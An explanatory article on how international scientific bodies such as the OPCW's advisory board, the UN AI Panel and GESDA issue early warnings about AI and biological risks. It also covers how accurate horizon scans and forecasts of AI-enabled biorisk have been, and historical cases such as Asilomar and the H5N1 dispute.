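# International scientific bodies and early warning of AI and biological risks

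## What these bodies do and how to judge an early warning

International scientific bodies advise governments on problems that cross borders. Some belong to a treaty organisation or to the United Nations; others are private foundations or loose networks of researchers. Part of their work is early warning, which means saying publicly or officially that a named harm may occur, before it does. Governments especially want such warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, because research in both fields tends to advance faster than the rules.

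This work falls under science diplomacy, in which scientists and diplomats work together on questions that cross borders. The term spread after 2010, when the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science divided it into three parts: scientific advice for foreign policy, diplomacy that sets up scientific cooperation, and scientific cooperation that improves relations between states. In the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the two organisations reduced these to two, the effects of science on diplomacy and those of diplomacy on science, partly because people easily confused the original three. They were also less optimistic than before, describing science diplomacy as a tool that states and companies use for their own ends and that can serve rivalry as well as cooperation. A warning that passes through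 both professions has to satisfy scientists, who want to find out what is true, and diplomats, who want to advance their country's interests.

### The treaties and technologies concerned

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the main treaty on the biological side, has banned biological weapons since 1975. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that, fifty years later, the treaty's members still have no system for verifying that others comply. They can submit declarations known as confidence-building measures, but the BWC has no inspectors to check them. Chemical weapons have a stronger treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

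Biosecurity is the prevention of deliberate misuse or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. Much of its difficulty comes from dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to cause harm. Namdeo and Zhang (2024), in *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity*, give the example of experiments that add or remove a pathogen's functions. Public-health researchers rely on these experiments but cannot always predict whether the altered pathogen will be more or less virulent. The number of people able to do advanced biology has also grown. Namdeo and Zhang cite the price of sequencing one human genome, which fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, and describe a growing amount of work outside the institutions that regulators usually watch. According to Saric and colleagues, a large share of countries have no national oversight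 of dual-use research.

General-purpose AI and biological AI tools both matter here. General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. General-purpose AI can explain a laboratory method to a beginner in ordinary language, while biological tools usually give their best results to someone who already knows what to ask for. Chemistry has a similar split. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert working group named both large language models and specialised software for planning chemical syntheses among the tools that people could misuse.

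### Four kinds of body

That working group belonged to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, an example of an advisory board attached to a treaty. States nominate candidates, and the OPCW's Director-General appoints 25 of them to three-year terms as independent experts. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the board may make recommendations, but it meets in private. Its members must send formal messages to member governments through the OPCW's staff, and they need the Director-General's approval to send formal messages to anyone else. Governments take no part in the exchange between the board and the Director-General, except to note the Director-General's response to the board's reports. The OPCW (2021) says this arrangement protects the board's independence, and describes the board as the only advisory board with its own provision in a disarmament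 treaty.

Funding is the weaker part of the design. The OPCW's regular budget covers the board's ordinary sessions, but its temporary working groups and workshops, which do much of the detailed study, depend on a trust fund. In its *Call for Voluntary Contributions to the Trust Fund* (2025), the OPCW reported that 19 states had paid into the fund since 2006 and that about €131,000 remained at the end of 2024. One in-person meeting of a working group costs €35,000 to €40,000, so the balance would have covered three. The European Union and the United States gave money for the AI group, and China hosted one of its meetings.

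Assessment panels do little or no research of their own. Their members read published work and set out what is known, what is uncertain and what nobody has studied, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. The newest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, which the UN General Assembly established in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. According to Minkara at the UN Information Center in Washington, their first term runs from February 2026 to February 2029.

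The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may describe what the evidence implies for a policy but may not tell governments to adopt it. Staff support comes from existing UN resources. States, foundations and companies may also donate, provided that the UN makes the donations public. An AI company could therefore help pay for the panel that assesses its products. The General Assembly also confined the panel to non-military matters, so its remit excludes AI in a state's weapons programme.

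Foresight institutions look further ahead, at research that has not yet become a product or a policy problem. One of these is the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), which the Swiss and Geneva governments set up in 2019. According to GESDA's *Who we are* page, the Swiss government appoints the chair and vice-chair of the foundation's board. The federal government is contributing 3 million Swiss francs a year for ten years from 2023, which covers just under a third of GESDA's basic costs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Science diplomacy* (2022). Private donors supply some of the rest. Swissinfo's *GESDA launches scientific diplomacy course* reports 8 million francs from the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, for a training curriculum. GESDA publishes a yearly survey of scientific trends, and more than 500 scientists contributed to the first edition. It can also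 propose action and start it, but no government has to respond to anything it publishes. In a press release, GESDA (2024) listed synthetic biology among the fields in which it might launch its own initiatives from July 2026.

Unofficial networks of scientists have the most freedom but the least official standing. The best known grew out of a 1957 meeting in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where the philanthropist Cyrus Eaton paid for researchers from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. No government had appointed them as delegates, so they could recommend whatever they agreed on, but nobody had to listen. Diplomats call such informal talks "track two" and official negotiations "track one". Namdeo and Zhang think that track two has become an important complement to biosecurity regulation, partly because it can include people whom official channels miss. The boundary between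 the tracks is not sharp. One of Namdeo and Zhang's examples is a 2022 meeting on the release of engineered organisms, which the iGEM Foundation, a synthetic biology non-profit, organised at Wilton Park, an agency of the British foreign ministry.

### From a first sign to a response

Getting from a first sign of danger to an international response takes five steps, whichever body is involved. First, someone notices the sign, by chance or through horizon scanning (a structured search by experts for developments that may matter later). Second, experts weigh the evidence, which is usually thin at that point. Third, they try to get more information from those who hold it, often companies or governments with reasons to keep it private. Fourth, they agree on a warning. Fifth, someone acts. A failure at any step can stop the process. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five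 would succeed only about a third of the time.

The OPCW's work on AI shows how long the sequence can take even when nothing obvious goes wrong. The organisation dates its attention to AI from 2012, when its advisory board noted the growth of shared databases of chemicals, especially biologically active ones, though that remark was more about data than AI. A workshop in Brazil discussed AI applications directly in 2017. The board then moved on to weighing the subject. It gave AI its own section in a 2018 report, held a two-day workshop in 2022, and in 2023 urged the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely for both risks and opportunities.

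Information-gathering picked up in 2024 with a meeting of outside experts and a conference in Morocco that drew 190 participants. The Director-General announced the working group that July. Its 15 members worked through 2025, heard 26 presentations, and issued 16 recommendations in March 2026, more than thirteen years after the first notice.

Several of those recommendations concern information the OPCW does not yet have. The group wanted staff to keep a list of companies that sell AI software for planning syntheses, with special attention to platforms that anyone can use without an identity check. It also asked for a list of signs of misuse. The OPCW can approach the companies and raise their awareness, but the recommendation depends on persuading them.

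The OPCW board aims for consensus among its scientists, but if they cannot reach it, the report includes the minority view. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the group's instruction to work by consensus. For the diplomats, this is a stricter rule than the OPCW board's. In practice, a decision passes only if no state objects, so disagreement can leave them without a document.

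### Four questions to ask of a warning

One measure of an early warning is its lead time, the time between the warning and the harm. Lead time starts when someone makes the warning public or delivers it officially, since a private suspicion gives nobody else a chance to prepare. If the harm has not happened, the lead time has no end date yet.

One test of a warning is how specific it is. The OPCW board's 2012 remark about databases gave officials very little guidance on what to do next. In 2026, the working group suggested signs of misuse that officials could look for, including unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms and purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose. Vague warnings are also hard to prove wrong, so they can make a forecaster's record look better than it is.

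A warning is easy to judge as right if the harm it named happened roughly as described. If the harm did not happen, the warning may have been a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted, or people may have acted and prevented it.

The remaining question is uptake, meaning what governments, companies or researchers did because of the warning. Uptake ranges from weak, such as a citation in a speech, to strong, such as a new rule or a cancelled experiment. Action that follows a warning is not always caused by it, since governments sometimes announce measures they had planned before the warning.

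The third question is the hardest because a prevented crisis leaves no trace. Suppose, for illustration, that experts warn of a hundred separate dangers, each with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a crisis within a decade, and that timely action halves that chance. We would expect ten crises without action and five with it. Of the ninety-five dangers that did not become crises, ninety would have come to nothing anyway and action would have prevented five, but nobody could tell which five. A sceptic could therefore cite ninety-five unfulfilled warnings, and the advisers could not name a single crisis they had prevented, even though they had halved the number.

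The ninety are strictly false alarms, even though the experts' estimate of one in ten was correct every time. A warning with a probability is therefore hard to judge on its own. A fair test needs many warnings, recorded with their dates and probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

The record of past warnings is also skewed because investigators often find an ignored warning after a catastrophe, while few people open an inquiry into a danger that faded away. A collection of famous disasters will therefore include many neglected warnings but almost no evidence of how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. This imbalance may also lead advisers to warn too often, since missing a catastrophe is more likely to end a career than raising a false alarm that is soon forgotten. Comparing cases, such as countries that acted on a warning and similar countries that did not, gives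 some help in judging advice. That may be impossible for dangers that would strike everywhere at once. The best available evidence is then the uptake of the advice, which measures its influence but not whether it was good.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The earlier a warning comes, the harder it is to make specific, for a reason that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out in 1980. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it will do harm and still be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know about the harm, change has become slow and expensive.

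Technologies get harder to control for social reasons as much as technical ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a new technology until some groups have an interest in keeping it. By the time there is enough evidence to support a rule, those groups are there to oppose it. The expert panels on AI call a closely related problem the evidence dilemma.

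Early warning is meant to ease the first half of the dilemma by providing some knowledge sooner. Anticipatory governance, which means preparing rules and institutions while a technology is still taking shape, is meant to use that knowledge before the second half takes hold. Collingridge did not think better prediction alone would be enough. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticises later writers for citing the dilemma constantly but paying much less attention to his remedies. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they could correct later, and favour systems made of many small units over a few large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. He also thought experience with similar technologies could help people avoid the biggest mistakes before they understood the new one in detail.

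How a government should respond to a doubtful warning depends partly on how easily it can reverse the response. A temporary pause on one type of experiment is easy to lift, and if the warning is false, the pause delays research by some months. Waiting for firmer evidence may do far more harm if the warning is right, because by then the technology may have spread too widely for a pause to have much effect. The case for acting early is weaker when the response is hard to undo, for example when a ban drives researchers out of a field or abroad.

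## How expert panels scan for new risks, and how accurate they are

Experts have run horizon scans in fields from conservation to poverty reduction, and the method is well developed. But they have seldom gone back to score their old lists, so it is hard to know how often their warnings were right. Forecasts that attach a probability to a named event are easier to check. In two recent checks, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory.

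### How a scan works

Most scans derive from the Delphi technique, in which experts give their judgements separately and anonymously, learn what the others think, and judge again. The aim is to pool what a group knows without letting its most senior or talkative members decide the outcome. Two scans of bioengineering illustrate the procedure. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) drew on 27 participants from Britain and the United States. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with people from six continents, half of whom had not taken part before.

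| | Wintle and colleagues | Kemp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 38 |
| Candidate issues | 70 | 83 |
| Shortlist | 34 | 41 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Final list | 20 | 20 |

Each participant began by proposing two to five issues that were new, plausible and likely to matter. The organisers were careful about how broad an issue should be, because broad topics tend to score well but are usually familiar already and too vague to guide decisions. Wintle and colleagues circulated an example in which dual-use research as a whole was too broad, a single symposium about an American moratorium was too narrow, and the changing regulation of gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, was about right.

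The participants then privately gave every candidate issue a mark out of 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact, and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people mark generously and others spread their marks widely, so the organisers converted each mark into a z-score, which is the mark minus that person's average, divided by the standard deviation of that person's marks. For example, a mark of 800 from a participant who averages 700 with a standard deviation of 50 becomes a z-score of 2, a strong endorsement. The same mark from a participant who averages 500 with a standard deviation of 300 becomes a z-score of 1. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept roughly the top half.

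Before the workshop, at least two people looked into each surviving issue. Wintle and colleagues generally picked people who were not experts on the issue and had not proposed it. Kemp and colleagues called them "cynics". At the 2019 workshop, 25 of the 38 participants discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and whoever had proposed it could not speak until at least three others had. Everyone then scored the issues again, still anonymously and without trying to reach agreement, and the twenty with the highest averages made the final list.

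The 2016 group made a few late changes, such as replacing brain–machine interfaces after deciding that they fell outside biological engineering. Neither team ranked its final twenty issues, because the scores were too close together. Both sorted them by whether they expected each to matter within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

Discussion changed the results a great deal. In the 2020 scan, eleven of the final twenty issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top twenty after the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked. It suggests that people changed their minds, but doesn't show that their judgments improved. Some of the change may also have come from the absence of thirteen people who scored in the first round but missed the workshop.

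The experts agreed only weakly in the first round. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.15, and the median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. Wintle and colleagues call the agreement substantial, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with figures this low, a different group of equally qualified people could easily have produced a different list. The 2020 list did differ substantially from the 2017 one, although Kemp and colleagues had also widened the definition of bioengineering, and the science had advanced.

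Forecasting exercises tend to overlook unlikely events with very large effects. To counter this, the second team secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the first pair's nine proposals reached the final list, compared with 20 of 83 overall. That rate is promising, but with only nine proposals it could easily be luck.

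The demand for novelty can also exclude serious risks that are already well known. Wintle and colleagues left out the extreme risk from small groups with malicious intent and growing access to resources, because bioengineers already discussed it widely. They stress that their list does not show the most important issues, so a minister who read it as a ranking of dangers would miss what may be the gravest one.

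Even so, the issues were not very new to the people who chose them. On average, 69% of the 2020 participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. But an issue can be familiar to specialists and unknown to governments, and a scan is most useful then. *Trouble on the horizon* (2024), a review of futures research on invasive species, takes a stricter view. It argues that a horizon scan should look for issues at the margins of current research or beyond it, and that a survey of hot topics does not by itself count as one.

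### How the issues turned out

Kemp and colleagues reported developments on four of the twenty issues in the 2017 list. The most striking was human genome editing, which Wintle and colleagues had expected to matter within five years. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. (Kemp and colleagues misdate this to late 2019.) Wintle and colleagues were right about the subject and the timing, but they had worried mostly about parents and governments with the money to seek advantages for future generations, and the first known case came from a single researcher's project.

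The 2017 scan also correctly predicted that vaccine platforms, which are methods that developers can adapt quickly to a new disease, would become important, but it placed that more than ten years away. COVID-19 arrived about two years after the scan. By May 2020, many of the vaccine candidates in testing came from platforms first used against influenza, SARS or Ebola.

The other two issues are weaker evidence of the panel's foresight. One was military funding of biological engineering, which remained substantial. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had supplied almost 60% of US funding for synthetic biology in 2014, so continued interest was easy to predict. The other was enhanced photosynthesis. A 2018 study reported about 20% more plant growth in field conditions, but researchers were already working on this when the panel met.

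Some of the 2020 issues can now be checked too. Kemp and colleagues expected machine learning to make it much easier, within five years, to design proteins for a chosen function. They warned that someone could use the same methods to make agents more lethal or more selective than existing ones. The prediction about protein design held up well, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on protein design and on predicting protein structures with AI. Kemp and colleagues also thought replacement organs from gene-edited pigs were more than ten years away. Surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, less than two years after publication.

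The scan's accuracy depends on what its dates mean. Pig organs were still far from routine in 2022, and a longer horizon may prove right for ordinary hospital use. Wintle and colleagues relate "relevance" to how soon an issue could measurably affect risks to society, but they admit that the measure is subjective and fuzzy. A scan would be much easier to score if it dated a specific event, such as the first transplant into a living patient.

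Neither final list included general-purpose AI that could guide a beginner through laboratory work, which has since become a main concern of biosecurity experts. The 2017 scan came closest with an item on automated laboratories, in which Wintle and colleagues expected AI-based software to design and analyse experiments and so reduce the specialist skills people would need.

Checking only the issues that later made the news makes a list look more accurate than it is. A fair review would cover all twenty issues, decide in advance what counts as success, and look for major developments that the panel missed. Kemp and colleagues suggest pairing future scans with systematic reviews of their accuracy. As evidence that the method works, they cite a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on health, which had been accurate on 14 of 18 issues, and conservation scans that identified microplastics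 and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. These results are encouraging, but 14 out of 18 means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were.

There is better evidence that people use scans. According to Wintle and colleagues, a scan of Antarctic science led to roadmaps that national programmes have used to guide their investment, and Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has used the annual conservation scans in its planning. Wintle and colleagues avoid claiming that a scan caused the developments it listed.

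### The WHO's scan of dual-use research

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a scan of dual-use concerns, led by Luke Kemp. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, an international group of experts looked two decades ahead and chose 15 priorities. One reason for a body like the WHO to scan for dual-use risks is that the people closest to the research often do not. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported in 2022 that another WHO group had found "often little basic awareness" of such risks among scientists, research managers and funders. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who helped write that group's report, told the news service that these people also had few incentives to identify misuse.

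Some of the 2021 priorities are easier to test than others. One concerned the large increase in funding for COVID-19 research. The WHO warned that within five years this funding might help researchers develop better countermeasures but also discover more virulent strains, as quoted in Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny*. Almost nothing could prove this warning wrong, because it covers both a good and a bad outcome and presents each only as a possibility.

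Another priority was peptide bioregulators, small molecules that act on cell receptors and change how cells work. The WHO's experts thought people might use them on the central nervous system for "soldier enhancement, crowd suppression and behaviour manipulation", as Science|Business reported. Because the experts specified a type of substance, a target and some uses, officials would have a better idea what to look for. Kemp and colleagues had listed a similar danger the year before, under the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry, and placed it more than ten years away. It is too early to tell whether either warning was accurate.

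The scan also listed the continuing lack of a global framework for dual-use research. Soon afterwards, on 13 September 2022, the WHO issued a guidance framework for responsible use of the life sciences, which *Public health round-up* describes as the first global, technical and normative framework of its kind. The WHO was already developing this framework when it published the scan, and several countries had asked it for global standards in 2021, so the framework was coming anyway, though the scan may have helped the case for it.

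The framework did not close the gap either. It is guidance, which the WHO expected countries to implement in different ways. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) still describes fragmented national rules and uneven oversight by institutions. The warning about fragmentation was therefore accurate, though it described an existing problem more than a new one.

### Why a good panel still raises false alarms

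None of these checks counts false alarms, which can outnumber correct warnings even when a panel catches most of the real problems. Suppose a hypothetical panel reviews 200 candidate issues, 10 of which will become serious problems if nobody acts. The panel flags 8 of those 10, but it also flags 10% of the other 190, or 19 issues that would have come to nothing. Only 8 of its 27 flags, about 30%, are right.

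The panel in this example is very good, catching four-fifths of the serious issues and correctly passing over nine-tenths of the harmless ones. Most of its flags are wrong because harmless issues are so much more common than serious ones. If only 2 of the 200 issues were serious, a panel with the same skill would catch 1.6 of them on average and raise almost 20 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags would be right.

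Its list would still be useful. A flagged issue has a 30% chance of becoming serious, compared with 5% for an issue chosen at random from the original 200. Only 2 of the 173 unflagged issues, about 1%, would become serious. A government could reasonably study all 27 flagged issues, since studying them costs little, but it would need more evidence before spending heavily to address any of them.

A second panel could provide that evidence. If it were as skilled as the first and reviewed the 27 flags, it would keep about 6.4 of the 8 real problems and 1.9 of the 19 false alarms, so 77% of its flags would be right. But requiring both panels to agree would raise the number of serious issues missed from 2 to 3.6 out of 10. The calculation also assumes that the second panel makes its mistakes independently of the first. In the bioengineering scans, the same people scored both rounds and had just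 spent a day talking to one another before the second, so their second scores add less information than a new panel's would.

The numbers do not apply directly to those scans, because their lists include hoped-for developments as well as dangers. If drought-tolerant crops fail to arrive, that is a disappointment rather than a false alarm. Both scans also ended with exactly twenty issues, and a fixed length means experts will include weaker candidates when there are too few strong ones and leave out strong ones when there are too many.

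### GESDA and its Radar

GESDA, the Geneva foresight foundation, scans on a larger scale and with a different purpose. Gual Soler (2025), in *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy*, writes that its founders wanted it to address three questions: what it means to be human in an age of robots and gene editing, how technology can reduce inequality, and how to supply the world with food and energy while protecting the environment. Its yearly survey, the Science Breakthrough Radar, describes advances expected in about 40 fields over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and their likely effects on society. GESDA draws on thousands of researchers, including social scientists and humanities scholars, and revises the survey continually.

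Some of the Radar's material comes from a single research team. For GESDA's *Science Lens*, a report on the future of research, the team reviewed scientific literature and policy reports, observed researchers at work, and surveyed them about AI, data management and open science. They chose case studies where new technology was changing research quickly, investment was already high, the stakes were large and the outcome was uncertain. They acknowledge that they left out other topics for lack of space, and that their outlook reflects their position at a well-established academic institution in the richer part of the world. The report is a considered expert essay, without the rounds of anonymous scoring that Wintle and Kemp used to limit the influence of any one group.

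On AI, the team argues that its spread through research is reproducing inequalities between well-funded and poorly funded groups. They think countries need to collaborate to turn principles such as transparency and accountability into technical practice, and that the rush to develop AI leaves too little time to consult the public or study long-term effects. They also warn of "policywashing", meaning rules that accommodate existing technology with only minor adjustments. These concerns are reasonable, and the last is close to Collingridge's. But the team names no specific event or date, so it would be hard to judge in ten years whether they had been right.

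The Radar also covers synthetic biology, and Gual Soler lists biosecurity among the areas where others are adopting GESDA's methods. The foundation has produced fewer results in these areas so far than in quantum computing, where it has set up an institution.

The 2021 Radar identified quantum computing as a technology that could disrupt areas including battery design, drug discovery, finance and national security. The experts expected the first effects on society in five to ten years and thought applications in cryptography would mature first. GESDA then brought together a task force of researchers, diplomats, companies and civil society groups. They met in structured workshops that GESDA calls "Anticipatory Situation Rooms", where participants work out each other's motives and constraints before designing anything. By the end of 2022, all the members had agreed to commit time and resources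 to a new body, the Open Quantum Institute.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, now hosts the institute, and the Swiss bank UBS supports it. The institute's staff have identified 18 problems facing UN organisations and charities that quantum computers might help solve, such as finding new antibiotics and detecting water leaks. The institute also gives researchers in countries without quantum computers access to machines and simulators through the cloud, and runs training events in countries including Costa Rica and Ghana.

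Going from a published forecast to firm commitments in little more than a year is fast by diplomatic standards. The OPCW took more than thirteen years to get from its first remark on AI-related databases to its working group's recommendations. But GESDA did not need every government to agree, and its offer was easier to accept because the Open Quantum Institute mainly spreads the benefits of a technology. Gual Soler criticises most anticipatory governance frameworks for concentrating on threats. The institute gives little indication of whether GESDA could persuade a company to hold back a product, which is quite different from persuading it to share access to its computers.

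It is also too early to judge from the institute whether the forecast was accurate. The Radar predicted effects five to ten years from 2021, and that period, 2026 to 2031, has only just begun. The institute might itself help bring about some of those effects, which would make the forecast harder to score.

GESDA also claims to have contributed to Switzerland's recent term on the UN Security Council. Swiss diplomats used its expertise to bring the consequences of new technology before the Council. They also led negotiations on a presidential statement that, according to Gual Soler, recognised for the first time the role of science in fulfilling the Council's mandate. Such a statement shows that governments were paying attention, but it commits them to little. Gual Soler's report is a GESDA publication, so its account of the foundation's influence is not independent.

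### Putting probabilities on an AI-enabled epidemic

Panels that scan for new risks tell governments which ones to watch but usually not how likely they are. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models gained certain abilities.

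In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. If the risk stayed constant for ten years, 0.3% a year would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in that time, and 1.5% would mean about 14%.

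Most of the experts expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, suggested that it already had. AI therefore appears to have met part of the condition they attached to the higher figure years before most of them expected. This mistake matters for early warning because an expert who thinks an ability is five years away will see no need to hurry to prepare for it.

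Forecasters made the opposite error in a later study. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

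 The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest and the virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Experienced virologists may have forgotten how much of their skill a beginner lacks, though Parry and colleagues do not test this. There is a case for having both virologists and generalists on a panel, but one trial is not enough evidence for governments to replace virologists with generalists.

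The two errors are compatible because the virology test measures whether a model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, while the trial measured whether beginners could do the work with a model's help. The forecasters in the first study expected models to do well on the test later than they did, and those in the second expected models to help beginners in the laboratory more than they did. The trial provides little evidence about more recent models.

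Learning the result only slightly changed people's views of the larger danger. Parry and colleagues had also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

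The range of answers also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result. People in a group often move towards the middle answer whether or not it is right, which is why the bioengineering scanners kept their scores anonymous.

Nobody will be able to check the epidemic forecasts directly for a very long time. The chance of fifty years without such an epidemic would be about 86% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and about 47% if it were 1.5%. Fifty years without one would therefore be less than twice as likely under the lower figure. Accuracy on questions with quick answers doesn't help much either, because the fifteen people who best predicted the trial gave a median risk of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's.

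Shorter-term forecasts can at least show whether events are moving towards the more dangerous scenarios. After seeing the first result, the participants expected 7% of beginners with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also said their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with language models and only 5% without.

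## Scientists who warned about their own research: from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Horizon scans gather opinions across many fields, but some of the best-known warnings in biology came from researchers who decided that their own work, or work they hoped to do, might be dangerous. In the usual account, these researchers see the danger first because they know what will soon be possible. They publish a warning, voluntarily stop the riskiest experiments, and ask funders or governments for rules.

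Researchers who give up their own experiments are easier to believe than a panel that gives up nothing, and they can stop the same day, while a government may need months to write a rule. But their careers and grants are at stake, and they tend to worry most about the dangers they know how to control. They also aren't always the first to notice a danger. In the three cases here, the first effective objections came from people slightly further from the work.

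### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who studied tumour viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

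By 1973 a simpler technique had made such experiments possible in many laboratories. Researchers at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and it turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider issuing guidelines for such work, and called for an international meeting.

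About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions based on estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would stay off limits. The NIH issued its rules in June 1976. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that the rules sorted experiments by risk and matched them to the biosafety levels that American laboratories had recently adopted.

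The letter was specific enough that biologists could tell whether the pause covered their next experiment. Researchers appear to have kept to the pause, and other governments, including Britain's, drew up their own rules.

It is less clear that the warning was right. In the late 1970s NIH researchers tested one of the feared hazards directly and found that the DNA of a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules soon afterwards, and no known epidemic has come from the kind of bacteria that worried Berg's group. Much of the alarm was therefore probably false. It also held up most of the deferred work for only about seven months, after which the work could resume with precautions.

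The organisers had confined the agenda to accidents, excluding deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes. Misuse was a large omission because the Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would apply the new techniques to pathogens, as defectors revealed from 1989 onwards. Rules designed to stop bacteria escaping from open, publicly funded laboratories had no effect on that programme.

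Historians also doubt that Asilomar was the model of scientific conscience that people remember. Luis Campos of Rice University told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates arguing on both sides. The participants mostly discussed technical questions and said little about the people the technology might affect. Campos adds that they began to settle on guidelines only after lawyers raised the question of liability. Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that scientists kept control of decisions by treating the hazard as a technical problem of containment. Some of the public objected, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents looked into them.

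The timing was also fortunate. Stanford and the University of California applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first company to build its business on it, opened in 1976. The NIH rules bound only institutions that took NIH funding, so companies followed them voluntarily. If Berg's group had called for the pause a few years later, it would have been asking an industry to stop, and many of the people at the meeting would have owned shares in that industry.

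### The H5N1 dispute

H5N1 is a bird influenza that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. It had not caused a pandemic because it did not spread easily between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. The NIH had funded both teams, but the public dispute began only when the results were ready for publication.

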